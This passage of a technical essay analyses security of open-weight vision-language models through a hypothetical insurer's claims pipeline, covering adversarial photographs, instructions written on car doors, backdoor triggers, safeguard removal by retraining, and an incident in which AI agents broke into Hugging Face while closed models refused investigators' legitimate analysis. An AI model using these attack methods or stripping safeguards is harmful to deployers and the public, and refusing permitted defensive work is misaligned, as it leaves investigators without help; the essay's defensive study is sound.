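Liu, Zhang and Xiao conclude that an index needs the same protection as the documents it was built from. A hospital, for example, would restrict who can read the embeddings of its scans, encrypt backups and delete a scan's embeddings along with the scan. This requires more storage management, is somewhat less convenient and may rule out a cheap outside host. Encryption on disk doesn't protect against the host, because an ordinary similarity search needs unencrypted embeddings in memory.

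Methods that need less computation change the embeddings, and several have already failed. Shuffling keeps search results identical and seemed to work until Liu, Zhang and Xiao trained a model to restore the order. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that multiplying all embeddings by a secret number also fails, because an attacker can rescale each one to length 1. Training an encoder with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can influence it, gives formal guarantees but reduces accuracy, according to *TrustCLIP* (2026). Those guarantees cover the training data, so they don't by themselves protect pictures a deployer later adds to the store.

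Merging embeddings looks more promising. Reducing their number to a third kept 99.2 percent of search quality, and the attack then recovered fewer words than the comparison with public pages. But Liu, Zhang and Xiao did not try to recover the positions of merged embeddings, as they had done to defeat shuffling. Merging also wouldn't stop someone who has a document from checking whether the store contains it. They could compute its embeddings with the public encoder, merge them the same way and look for a match.

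## Combining safeguards in one pipeline

No safeguard described so far covers a whole pipeline, so a deployer has to combine several and know which gaps remain. For example, a hypothetical motor insurer receives 1,000 claims a day, each with a photograph of the damage and a short account of the accident. An open-weight model with a frozen public encoder runs on the insurer's own servers, assesses the damage and can open a payment request. Some claimants want the model to assess a scratched door as a crushed one.

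### The insurer as operator

A developer that serves a closed model can check who its customers are, restrict what passes through its API and oversee where they use the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that the developer loses all three controls when it releases the weights, because they depend on controlling the interface. The insurer can take over all three because it already knows each claimant's name, policy and bank account, and every photograph passes through its servers.

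The insurer also takes on the consequences of the model's errors. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, warns that a business hosting its own model may have no provider to indemnify it for inaccurate or discriminatory outputs. If the model approves payment for damage that never happened, the insurer may well bear the loss alone.

| Stage | Threat | Control | Operator | Still uncovered |
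|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Download | altered copy of the model | check of the publisher's signature | security team | backdoor planted by the publisher |
| 2. Loading | hidden code, flaws in the serving software | safe file format, no repository code, prompt updates | IT operations | flaws nobody has reported |
| 3. Preparation | malformed files, altered pixels | photographs only, re-saved and lightly blurred | claims platform team | perturbations designed to survive blurring, legible text |
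| 4. Encoding | shifted embeddings | hardened encoder, detector | machine-learning team | larger changes, adaptive attacks |
| 5. Generation | injected instructions | answers chosen from fixed lists | machine-learning team | wrong choice from a list |
| 6. Checking | plausible but false assessment | comparison with the policy and accident report | claims department | false claims that match both |
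| 7. Action | payment for damage that doesn't exist | payment limits, human approval | claims and finance departments | small false claims, careless approval |

Some of these controls prevent things the insurer might want. A model that needs code from its repository won't load until someone has reviewed that code, and claimants can't send videos or links. These restrictions protect the server from attacks like the one on vLLM that combined an invalid picture with a malicious video, provided a separate, isolated program re-saves each photograph first.

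### Checking the model before the first claim

In *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, Scovetta (2026) announced a joint Microsoft and NVIDIA paper advising companies in the insurer's position. According to Help Net Security, the two companies recommend establishing where a model came from before testing how it behaves. Behavioural tests can't identify a file, and a backdoored model passes them if no test contains the trigger.

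Doing the checks in this order also makes other people's tests usable. A published safety evaluation applies to the insurer's copy only if the copy is identical to the model that the evaluators tested. The insurer would therefore proceed as follows:

1. Check the signature, using the procedure that the Coalition for Secure AI describes. NVIDIA signs weights, configuration files and tokenizers as one unit, so a valid signature also rules out a swapped configuration file.
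2. If the model has no signature, record its integrity as an open risk, as the joint paper advises. The insurer could then require human approval for every payment until it has better evidence.
3. Test the exact files that passed, and repeat the tests after any change to them.

Repeating the tests matters because the insurer may want to compress the model to fit cheaper hardware. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that compressing, merging or fine-tuning a model can weaken its protections without changing its task performance. Testing how accurately the model assesses dents would not reveal such a loss.

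A signature cannot expose a backdoor that the publisher planted, but an inspection of the weights might. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can plant a hidden payload in a capable agent model, and that advanced AI agents can identify such edits as anomalies. A backdoor spread over millions of parameters, like the one Fogel and colleagues planted, may look less anomalous. The insurer could add such an inspection, but a clean result would not justify removing the payment limits.

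### Four dishonest claims

Safeguards on embeddings help against some dishonest claims and are irrelevant to others.

| What the claimant sends | Effect of embedding-level safeguards | Other controls needed |
|---|---|---|
| a scratch, altered so that the model reports a crushed door | reduce the risk | comparison with the accident report, a person who looks at the photograph |
| a door with a legible note telling the model to approve the claim | hardening has no effect; some detectors may catch it | a filter for text in pictures, fixed answer lists, payment limits |
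| a door with a sticker that triggers a backdoor | unreliable | a signature check if a distributor planted the backdoor, payment limits if the publisher did |
| an unaltered photograph of another car's damage | none | a check of the number plate and earlier claims, a person |

In the last case, the model works correctly. The photograph does show a crushed door, its embedding is ordinary, and a perfect detector of adversarial images would let it through. The insurer needs the same fraud checks it would need without AI.

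One such check is a search for photographs that appeared in earlier claims. If the search compares embeddings from the same public encoder, a claimant can apply an untargeted attack to an old photograph, which moves its embedding away from the stored one. The search then finds no match, although the two pictures look alike to a person. A search that uses other features of the picture would not fail for the same reason.

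An output check also needs information that did not come from the attacker's picture. A second language model that reads only the sentence "the rear door is crushed" has nothing to check it against. Software that compares the sentence with the accident report may detect a conflict if the claimant described scraping a gatepost at walking speed. A claimant who controls both the photograph and the account can make them agree, so a garage's estimate or the other driver's report is better evidence.

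### Two detectors on one encoder

Suppose the insurer runs two detectors at stage 4, and each misses 10 percent of attacks. An attack gets past both only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, this happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of cases. In general, the share is

0.01 + 0.09ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the misses. With ρ at 0.5, 5.5 percent of attacks get through. With ρ at 1, the detectors always miss the same attacks, and the second one adds nothing to the first.

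A shared encoder can increase the correlation because both detectors compute their scores from E(X + δ). If the attacker brings this embedding close to that of a genuine photograph of a crushed door, both detectors receive what looks like an ordinary input. Adding detectors that use only the same embedding would not remove this difficulty.

Two detectors can miss the same attacks but raise false alarms on different honest claims, for example if their developers trained them on different harmless pictures. If each detector flags 1 percent of honest claims, their false alarms are independent, and the insurer reviews every claim that either one flags, it reviews 1 − 0.99² = 1.99 percent of honest claims, or about 20 a day instead of 10. In the worst case, the insurer nearly doubles its reviews and catches no additional attacks.

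Requiring both detectors to agree before raising an alert reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. If the detectors' errors are independent, the false alarm rate falls to 0.01 percent and the share of missed attacks rises to 19 percent. The insurer could combine the two rules by sending claims flagged by one detector to a slower automatic check and claims flagged by both to a person.

The published error rates of two detectors are not enough to work out how many attacks both would miss, particularly if the studies used different attacks. To measure this, the insurer has to run both detectors on the same test set. If each misses 100 of 1,000 attacks and 60 of these are the same, then 6 percent get past both, whereas multiplying the two miss rates would give 1 percent.

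Even a measured joint miss rate applies only to the attacks tested. An attacker who has copies of both detectors can try variations privately and submit one that passes. If attempts are independent and the joint miss rate is 1 percent, finding one takes 100 attempts on average, and the insurer sees none of them. An attacker without copies has to test variations by submitting claims under a real policy, and 99 in 100 of those claims raise an alert. Keeping the detectors private and limiting claims per policy therefore strengthen each other.

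Safeguards can also interfere with one another. VALD looks for pictures whose embeddings change a lot under light cropping or blurring, but a hardened encoder is designed to make embeddings change less when the picture changes. An insurer that installs both would at least have to reset VALD's thresholds, and some attacks might become harder to detect. Blurring every photograph at stage 3 could have a similar effect, because it removes part of the attack pattern before the detector checks the picture. The insurer should test the combination, because its performance can't be inferred from tests of the separate parts.

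### A private version of the encoder

The insurer can limit what an attacker knows by fine-tuning its copy of the encoder and keeping the new weights secret. A transfer test by Schlarmann and colleagues gives some support for this, because attacks computed on the original CLIP did not harm LLaVA when it used the FARE encoder.

Keeping an encoder's weights private looks less effective against stronger attacks, since Jia and colleagues often misled commercial models without access to their weights. A private encoder would therefore probably stop a claimant who follows a published method for attacking CLIP, but not a skilled one who prepares each picture on several surrogate models. Attacks also transfer most easily to near-copies of the model they were built on, so a small amount of extra training would protect the encoder less than a large amount.

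Keeping an encoder secret also takes ongoing work. RAND recommends isolating stored weights from outside access and regularly scanning the systems that manage them for vulnerabilities. Isolation mainly protects a public model from tampering, but it also has to protect a private encoder from theft, and an encoder of 400 million parameters fits on a memory stick. If the encoder were stolen, the insurer would have to train another one, but it might not know about the theft.

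### A second encoder from another family

A letter Microsoft published in July 2026 warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. A public encoder used in many products is also a single point of failure. The insurer could avoid depending on one encoder by running a second model whose encoder has a different design and training data.

Suppose the altered scratch changes the first encoder's output but not the second's. A detector that looks for unusual embeddings in the insurer's second encoder finds nothing, because that encoder produces the embedding of an ordinary photograph of a scratch. Software can detect the attack only by comparing the two assessments, which are "crushed" from the first encoder and "scratched" from the second.

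Such a comparison would probably catch most attacks computed on only one encoder. Yuan and colleagues' attack transferred much less well from a single surrogate, and Zhang and colleagues' hubs almost never worked on a less closely related model.

But an attacker who suspects a second encoder can optimise the image against both, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with groups of eight models. Their images failed against models outside the group, so hiding the second encoder's identity or modifying its weights should help. Jia and colleagues' results show that this protection is limited, since the features that unrelated encoders share are enough to cause many misdescriptions. CLIP and SigLIP would be a poor pair, because both learned by matching images with captions. A legible note on the car door works on any encoder that recognises text.

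Comparing the two models' judgments also creates work for human reviewers. If each model misjudges 5 percent of honest photographs and their errors are independent, they disagree on about 9.5 percent, or 95 claims a day. At five minutes each, reviewing these claims takes one person about eight hours. The insurer could use the second model only for claims above a certain amount, which would reduce the work but leave small claims with one check.

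### Limits on what an assessment may trigger

Every check on the picture can fail, so the insurer also limits the harm a false assessment can do. The model chooses the damaged part and one of four severity levels from fixed lists. Ordinary software looks up the price and takes the bank account from the policy. The model cannot enter an amount or an account number, so an instruction in the photograph to pay someone else has no effect.

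This removes results that attackers rarely achieve anyway, such as the exact phrases in Liu and Lao's tests. The model can still choose a wrong category, and misdescription attacks are much better at changing which subject it identifies as the main one than at producing exact phrases. The payment rules have to handle those errors.

Suppose an insurer pays €300 for a scratch and €4,200 for a crushed door, and its software approves payments automatically only up to €500. If an attacker makes the software mistake a scratch for a crushed door, the claim goes to a person. An attacker who stays within the limit to avoid review can gain at most €200 on a real scratch, or €500 if there is no damage. Limiting each policy to one automatic payment per year prevents the claimant from repeating the trick each week.

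These limits delay honest claimants. If 400 of the 1,000 daily claims exceed €500 and each takes five minutes to approve, the insurer needs about 33 hours of staff time a day, or about four full-time employees. A higher limit saves staff time but raises the possible loss per claim. The insurer can also set a daily ceiling on all automatic payments, which limits the total loss from an attack spread over many policies. Attackers could then use up the ceiling to make honest claimants wait.

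Human approval works against altered photographs because a perturbation can move an embedding a long way while a person looking at the photograph still sees only a scratch. The person who approves the payment must see the photograph, preferably before the model's assessment. If the screen shows only "rear door crushed, €4,200", the approver depends on the same encoder as the detectors and makes the same mistake. People are less reliable at catching a genuine photograph of someone else's car, so the approver also needs the policy and the claim history.

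### Controls that can change faster than weights

New attacks will appear after the insurer has installed these safeguards. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to watch for new variants of a model, changes in the repositories that distribute it, new misuse techniques and newly reported vulnerabilities. Because retraining and redistributing weights can lag behind new threats, they recommend keeping layered controls that a company can update quickly: input filters, output moderation, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight.

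The insurer's safeguards, including those at the embedding level, differ considerably in how quickly staff can change them. Staff can lower the automatic payment limit to zero within minutes. Changing a detector's threshold takes longer because they first have to measure false alarms on recent honest claims. A new hardened encoder requires training and new tests. In an emergency, the insurer would therefore do better to stop automatic payments first and repair the encoder afterwards.

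The joint paper sorts 30 types of risk into five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human and AI interaction, and bias. For the insurer, an altered photograph is mainly a cybersecurity problem, while number plates and faces in stored pictures raise data protection questions. None of the five categories is specific to images, and "input filtering" doesn't specify what a filter should look for in a photograph. Microsoft and NVIDIA plan further papers on the systems and applications built around models, and rules about payments would belong in those.

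NVIDIA and Microsoft both have a commercial interest in the subject. Microsoft sells security products. ITPro's *TrendAI targets open weight model gains with Nvidia Nemotron deal* describes a security product that runs NVIDIA's open-weight models on NVIDIA's hardware, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that NVIDIA expects to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Miller (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*, reports that both companies joined a campaign against broad restrictions on open models. Their statement that open weights alone do not determine a system's risk suits that campaign, though the insurer's case supports the statement. The advice on provenance takes little effort to follow, since NVIDIA says anyone can check its signatures with open-source tools.

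On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for assessing and reducing model risks that it developed with Microsoft and other partners. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the firm Artificial Analysis has built the two companies' list of risks into a safety index that tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests. The legitimate requests help expose models that look safe because they refuse too much. The insurer would still need its own tests on photographs of cars, because a model that refuses every harmful request can still mistake a scratch for a crushed door.

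## What publishing weights changes for attackers and defenders

The motor insurer can inspect and retrain its model because the developer published the weights. A dishonest claimant can download the same files and practise on them. The argument that publication lowers security has four premises:

1. Attackers gain exact knowledge of the model.
2. Nobody can recall the released copies or patch them all.
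3. Whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards.
4. One encoder reused in many products spreads one weakness to all of them.

All four claims are at least partly true, but they concern different adversaries. Exact knowledge of the model and shared encoders help outsiders, while removable safeguards help malicious operators.

### Exact knowledge of the model

In a transfer test by Schlarmann and colleagues, LLaVA used the hardened FARE encoder, and attacks computed on FARE itself did far more damage than attacks computed on the original CLIP. This suggests that attackers gain a lot from having the weights of the exact encoder a model uses.

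Attackers often succeed without exact knowledge of a model, so keeping its weights secret makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. Using only public surrogate models, Jia and colleagues misled closed commercial models on about two thirds of pictures.

Another objection is that defenders can see the flaws too. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Mazin Gilbert of the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation says that everyone can see vulnerabilities in open models, which also allows people to fix them. This is true of the serving software. Once someone had noticed the missing check in vLLM, its developers could add it. It is much less true of weights, because there is no one place in an encoder where a developer could correct its sensitivity to altered pixels. The known remedy, adversarial training, reduces accuracy somewhat and stops only some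 attacks.

### Copies that nobody can recall

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to an earlier version after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have rolled back gpt-oss-120b in this way, because it is an open-weight model that people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

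A developer still has some influence over a model after releasing its weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that stopping downloads can slow the model's spread, and that a safer replacement can make it obsolete sooner. Neither measure affects someone who already has a copy and wants to keep using it.

Old copies matter less, however, when the attacker is an outsider, because the outsider attacks the copy that the deployer runs, and the deployer can replace it. If the insurer installs a new encoder, the claimant's copy of the old one becomes only a surrogate. But every deployer has to make this change separately, whereas the provider of a closed model can protect all its customers with one update. Irrevocability also helps careful deployers, because nobody can change or withdraw the model they have tested.

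### Safeguards that the holder can remove

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch off the filters around it. Safeguards inside the weights take slightly more work to remove. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", meaning altered so that they no longer refuse requests. That count doesn't show how many people use them or for what. The evidence of harm is clearer for image generators. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

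Some developers have tried to train models so that later retraining does not easily restore unwanted behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute reports that people can undo current versions of these defences in minutes with dozens of training examples. Casper and colleagues found that the inventors of such defences often claim resistance to thousands of examples or more, but in other researchers' tests even the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that tests 21 open-weight language models against nine kinds of tampering, attributes part of the confusion to studies that use different attacks and measures of success.

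The best objection to this premise is that removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge it never acquired. A developer can therefore delete dangerous material from the data before training.

### Filtering the training data

The UK AI Security Institute says that filtering training data can resist hostile retraining more than ten times as well as defences added after training. The figure comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment the Institute ran with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained text models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used a keyword list to find documents that might concern biological threats, about 8 percent of the total. They discarded all of these documents or, in a milder version used late in training, only those a small classifier selected. The filtering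 took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests.

The team then retrained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, and the models still knew less about the subject than the unfiltered one. When the team retrained the models on Wikipedia text, the filtered ones learned nothing more about biological threats, while a defence added after training quickly stopped working. The Wikipedia result matters because honest deployers often retrain models on harmless text for their own purposes.

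The advantage of data filtering over later defences can be much smaller than tenfold. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared filtering with a common method for making a trained model forget. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing the filtering took 13 times as much retraining as undoing the forgetting when the filter had removed individual tokens, but only 1.5 times as much when it had removed whole documents.

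Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second step to filtering. Normal training changes the weights θ in the direction that lowers the model's prediction error ℓ. Every 50 steps, they took one step the other way on some of the medical documents they had filtered out:

θ ← θ + cη∇ℓ(θ)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient, η is the ordinary step size, and c makes the step three to five times as large. The model gets worse at medical text while it learns everything else. In the largest model, undoing this took 20 times as much retraining as undoing filtering alone. Other abilities declined only slightly, though the model did get worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

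Multiplying a very small cost by 20 can still leave it very small, as the computing costs show.

| Study | Model | Material removed | Retraining | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | text, 6.9 billion parameters | biological threats | 305 million tokens, resisted | about $50 per run |
| Maiwald and colleagues | proteins, 3 billion | viral proteins | about 0.8–1.3 billion tokens, performance restored | $47–79 |
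| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering only | text, 1 billion | medicine | 0.1 million tokens, performance restored | under 1 cent |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | text, 1 billion | medicine | 2.1 million tokens, performance restored | about 4 cents |

The $50 estimate in the first row and everything in the second row except the token count come from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). That token count and the costs in the last two rows are estimates based on the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token and the paper's price for computing time. They exclude the cost of finding settings that work.

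The rows are not directly comparable because the teams used different criteria. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about biological threats. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the text of medical papers, and it can probably get better at that partly by picking up the papers' style. On medical questions, their suppressed model still did worse than the one with filtering alone after about eight times as much retraining. Glarou and Jaggi's figures of a few cents therefore understate what it costs to restore usable knowledge.

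An individual could afford the computation in all three studies. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their 300 million tokens are not a large amount in absolute terms, and suggest that finding good training material may be the real obstacle. The collection they used cost over $200,000 to make, including its tests. Material is easier to find for some subjects than others. For example, a malicious operator who wants to restore knowledge of viral proteins can download the sequences from public databases.

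An operator can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, without retraining. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A defence added after training prevented this, but none of the combinations of defences they tried withstood retraining and supplied passages together.

### Multimodal models

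None of these filtering experiments used a model that accepts images, and O'Brien and colleagues list multimodal models as future work. Such models may be harder to protect by filtering, because a developer would have to filter images, including photographs of printed pages, as well as text. An operator could also supply the missing knowledge by showing the model a page from a book.

Results from filtering the training data of image generators are discouraging. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same generator on collections with different shares of unsafe pictures. Removing every picture that any of four automated judges had flagged reduced unsafe output only to 13.6 percent. Later retraining on entirely safe pictures raised unsafe output by 8.7 percentage points. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025)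 concludes that filtering a concept from the training data gives no protection once a generator's weights are public. Models like LLaVA answer questions about pictures instead of producing them, so these results are weak evidence of how well filtering would work on them.

Retraining can weaken a multimodal model's safety training. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) retrained Google's Gemma 3 4B on 1,500 pictures of faces paired with racist answers. They then asked it unrelated questions and had another model score the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 100. The average score rose from 1.4 to 70.7 on questions with pictures, but reached only 41.2 on text-only questions. After the lightest retraining they tried, the averages were 39.1 with pictures and 1.2 without, so a text-only test would have shown almost no harm.

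The two sets of questions were different, which may explain some of the gap. The retraining examples also contained pictures, which may have made the model more likely to misbehave when given one. The paper reports exactly the same score and margin of error, 39.12 ± 1.51, for a separate test in which only 10 percent of the training examples were harmful, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. Even so, tests of whether a multimodal model has kept its safeguards should include pictures.

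### One encoder in many products

Gemma 3 4B also reuses an encoder, a frozen copy of SigLIP. At least half of the models in Xiao's survey use SigLIP or CLIP, so an attacker who studies these two encoders learns something about many products.

Sharing an encoder spreads some weaknesses more than others. In tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, jailbreak images hardly ever transferred, even between models with the same encoder. Attacks that make a model misdescribe an image should transfer much better. Weaknesses can also become concentrated without publication. If one company sold access to a secret encoder and a hundred products used it, they would share its weaknesses too.

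When products share an encoder, one repair can also work for many of them. For example, any deployer whose product contains the same CLIP model can install FARE. The repair spreads more slowly than the weakness, because every deployer has to hear of the repair, accept the loss of accuracy and install it.

### Hostile inputs and hostile operators

An embedding-level safeguard protects an operator from hostile inputs. It does not protect the public from a hostile operator.

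Suppose a developer publishes a model with a hardened encoder and a detector that reads embeddings. A hospital that runs both is better protected against altered scans. Someone who wants help with a weapon can download the same package and delete the detector, which is a separate step in a program they control. They don't need to remove the hardened encoder, because it resists small pixel changes and doesn't stop the model from correctly describing an unaltered photograph of laboratory equipment.

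A developer can truthfully say that hardening makes a model safer to deploy, but not that it makes the model harder to misuse. Filtering the training data makes misuse harder, but current evidence suggests that it delays a capable operator only by hours of computing time, plus the time needed to collect the material that was filtered out.

### What defenders gain

Much of the defensive work described so far depended on public weights. FARE, TRAG and VLMShield all started from CLIP, which their developers could use without OpenAI's permission. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) cites four studies that hardened vision encoders by retraining them. A customer of a closed model can't retrain a weak encoder, and can only filter images before submitting them or ask the provider to improve it.

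Public weights also let people without ties to the developer inspect a model. According to Casper and colleagues, the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the most advanced ones. A developer can instead give selected auditors full access in private, but it might not choose the people most likely to find a fault.

In a blog post quoted by CBS News, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and considers the opposite at least as likely. For vision encoders, public weights have clearly helped researchers develop both attacks and defenses, but the attackers are ahead. Even the best hardened encoders lose much of their accuracy under strong attacks.

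Local use is the third advantage. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to send scans to another company, and no provider's filter can interrupt its work.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intrusion began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines. The agents then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

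The investigators wanted to use language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs. Reconstructing the attack required submitting the attackers' real commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because the safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused a large part of the work.

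The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They say the analysis took hours with AI instead of the usual days. Because they ran the model on their own servers, neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials mentioned in it left their company. OpenAI, whose models turned out to be responsible for the attack, confirms that the reconstruction with open models had already begun when its staff contacted Hugging Face.

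This is good evidence that safeguards on a closed model can obstruct legitimate defence when delay is harmful, but weaker evidence for publishing weights. A closed provider could have given vetted investigators access with fewer restrictions, although arranging this during an attack takes time and the data would still have left the company. A private licence to run a closed model locally would have provided that access and kept the data in-house. The account also comes from Hugging Face, whose business is distributing open models. The company explicitly says that its experience is no argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises choosing and checking a capable model that can run locally before an incident happens.

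The agents that broke in ran on closed OpenAI models, so keeping those weights private did not prevent the attack. The attackers' side of the case does not clearly support either side of the debate over publishing weights.

### Design or key

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Applying this rule, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, to AI requires deciding whether a model's weights are more like a cipher's design or its key.

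In some ways they resemble a key. Nobody can work out a model's weights from a description of its architecture, and an attacker who has them is better off than one who doesn't. But a good key has three properties that weights lack:

- It is quick to replace. The insurer can change a password in a minute, but a new encoder takes training and testing.
- It belongs to one user or a small group. Thousands of deployers may use the same public encoder.
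- A wrong key is useless. With a modern cipher, a key that has 127 of its 128 bits right still produces gibberish. An attack computed on the wrong encoders can still mislead a closed model more often than not.

If attacks built on one model often work on others, hiding or replacing a model's weights does little for security. Deployers should therefore assume that attackers know the weights or something close to them. Any secrets the system relies on should be ones that staff can change quickly, such as passwords and signing keys. Some controls, such as an insurer's limit on payments, work even if everyone knows them.

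Kerckhoffs's principle sets a standard for a secure system, but it doesn't imply that developers should publish weights, because publishing a system that fails the standard doesn't make it secure. Cryptographers trust well-known public ciphers because many people have tried to break them and failed. People have also tried for years to mislead public vision encoders, and they usually succeed.

The principle also does not apply to misuse. A cipher protects a message from someone who lacks the key, but a malicious operator has the weights, the code and the computer, so the defender has nothing left to keep secret from them.

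### The same pipeline with three encoders

The insurer could run its pipeline with a public encoder, a privately modified version of one, or a secret encoder trained from scratch. The rest of the pipeline stays the same.

| | Public | Privately modified | Wholly secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the claimant has | the exact encoder | a close relative | unrelated public encoders |
| How the claimant prepares a picture | computes and tests it in private | computes it on the relative and hopes it transfers | computes it on several surrogates and hopes it transfers |
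| Who can look for faults | anyone | anyone can study the original, the insurer its changes | the insurer and testers it invites |
| Cost to the insurer | none | moderate: hardening with FARE took about 0.2 percent of CLIP's training | very high: CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures |
| If the weights leak | nothing changes | protection falls to what the encoder itself provides | the same, and few outsiders have tested it |

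No study has tried the same attack on all three, so they can't be reliably ranked from published results. The test in which FARE withstood attacks computed on CLIP used a single surrogate and pixel changes of up to 4/255. The attacks that misled commercial models used several surrogates and changes of up to 16/255. On these figures, a private modification may look safer than a secret encoder only because it faced a weaker attack.

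The value of secrecy also depends on what happens when an attack fails. Suppose an altered picture of a scratch gets the claimant an extra €200 if the attack works, which happens 90 percent of the time against a public encoder and 50 percent of the time against a secret one (invented rates). Secrecy then lowers the claimant's expected gain from €180 to €100. But a failed attempt costs the claimant nothing, because the model classifies the damage as an ordinary scratch and the insurer pays the usual €300. The insurer loses less, but the claimant still has no reason to stop. Secrecy deters more if failed attempts are visible, for example because a detector flags them and the insurer investigates.

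Attackers may eventually reconstruct a component that a defender keeps secret. Casper and colleagues discuss systems in which a developer publishes most of a model and keeps a small part on its own server. In small models, attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part, and researchers don't yet know how much harder this is in large ones. The insurer's encoder would be a small hidden part of this kind, but it would be much harder to reconstruct because the claimant sees only the outcome of a claim.

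To choose between encoders, the insurer needs to know how each performs when the attacker has its weights. Suppose a hardened public encoder gets 60 percent of attacked pictures right. An unhardened secret one gets 80 percent right while it remains secret and 20 percent after a leak. If p is the probability that an attacker has obtained the weights, the secret encoder is better on average when

80(1 − p) + 20p > 60,

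that is, when p is below one third. The insurer can't measure p, but it could avoid much of this gamble by starting from the hardened public encoder and modifying it privately. If the modification doesn't weaken the hardening, a leak costs the insurer only the extra protection that secrecy gave.

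## Deciding whether to release the weights

The motor insurer can choose only among encoders that developers have released, and developers cannot take back weights once they have published them. The usual test for release is marginal risk, the harm a model would make possible beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. If anyone can already download three models that explain a dangerous procedure as well as a new one does, withholding the new one does not protect people from that procedure.

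*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* bases how much checking a release needs on how the model compares with the best closed models. Open models that surpass them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring, while models well below that level would need only simplified tests. The framework also reports that most current evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing ones.

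### Eight small releases

Suppose that untrained people with existing tools get 20 percent of the steps in a dangerous procedure right, and that experts consider 50 percent the most a society should tolerate (invented numbers). Developers may release a model if it adds at most 5 points to the best open model available. Eight models in a row each add 4 points:

20 + 8 × 4 = 52

Each release passes the test, but together they exceed the limit. If eight companies made the releases, no company added more than 4 points.

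Imprecise tests make the steps harder to detect. If a test's margin of error is four points, every developer in the example could truthfully report no clear difference from existing models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that on one of OpenAI's tests of biological knowledge, the best open and closed models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. Three more releases that each added two points would close that gap.

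Small increases in risk from successive open releases can add up to a large one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem and concludes that a company or regulator has to set a tolerable level of risk before measuring marginal risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to any policy that compares each open release only with the previous one. It also points out that closed models are a doubtful baseline for open ones, because providers can withdraw a closed model quickly. If that happens, the open release will have added more risk than its assessment counted.

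A fixed limit is not enough either. Once another developer's model has passed 50 percent, withholding an equally capable one prevents almost nothing. A developer therefore needs to measure both the change a release would make and the distance remaining to the limit.

Even the first figure is hard to estimate, because a release affects later releases. It raises the baseline for the next developer's assessment and can help build the next model. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the final phase of Inkling's training used data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. However, the *International AI Safety Report* notes that better defences can keep marginal risk low even as models improve.

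### The baseline for a shared encoder

Misuse assessments cover what a malicious operator could do with a model. A vision encoder generates no content, so its release would score close to zero for misuse risk. But thousands of deployers may build on it, and they mainly need to defend against outsiders who submit adversarial images.

For these deployers, the natural baseline is the encoder they would otherwise use. Suppose N products switch to the new encoder, a hostile picture succeeds with probability a₁ on the new encoder and a₀ on the old one when the attacker has the weights, and each product receives m such pictures a year. The release then changes the number of successful attacks by

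N × m × (a₁ − a₀).

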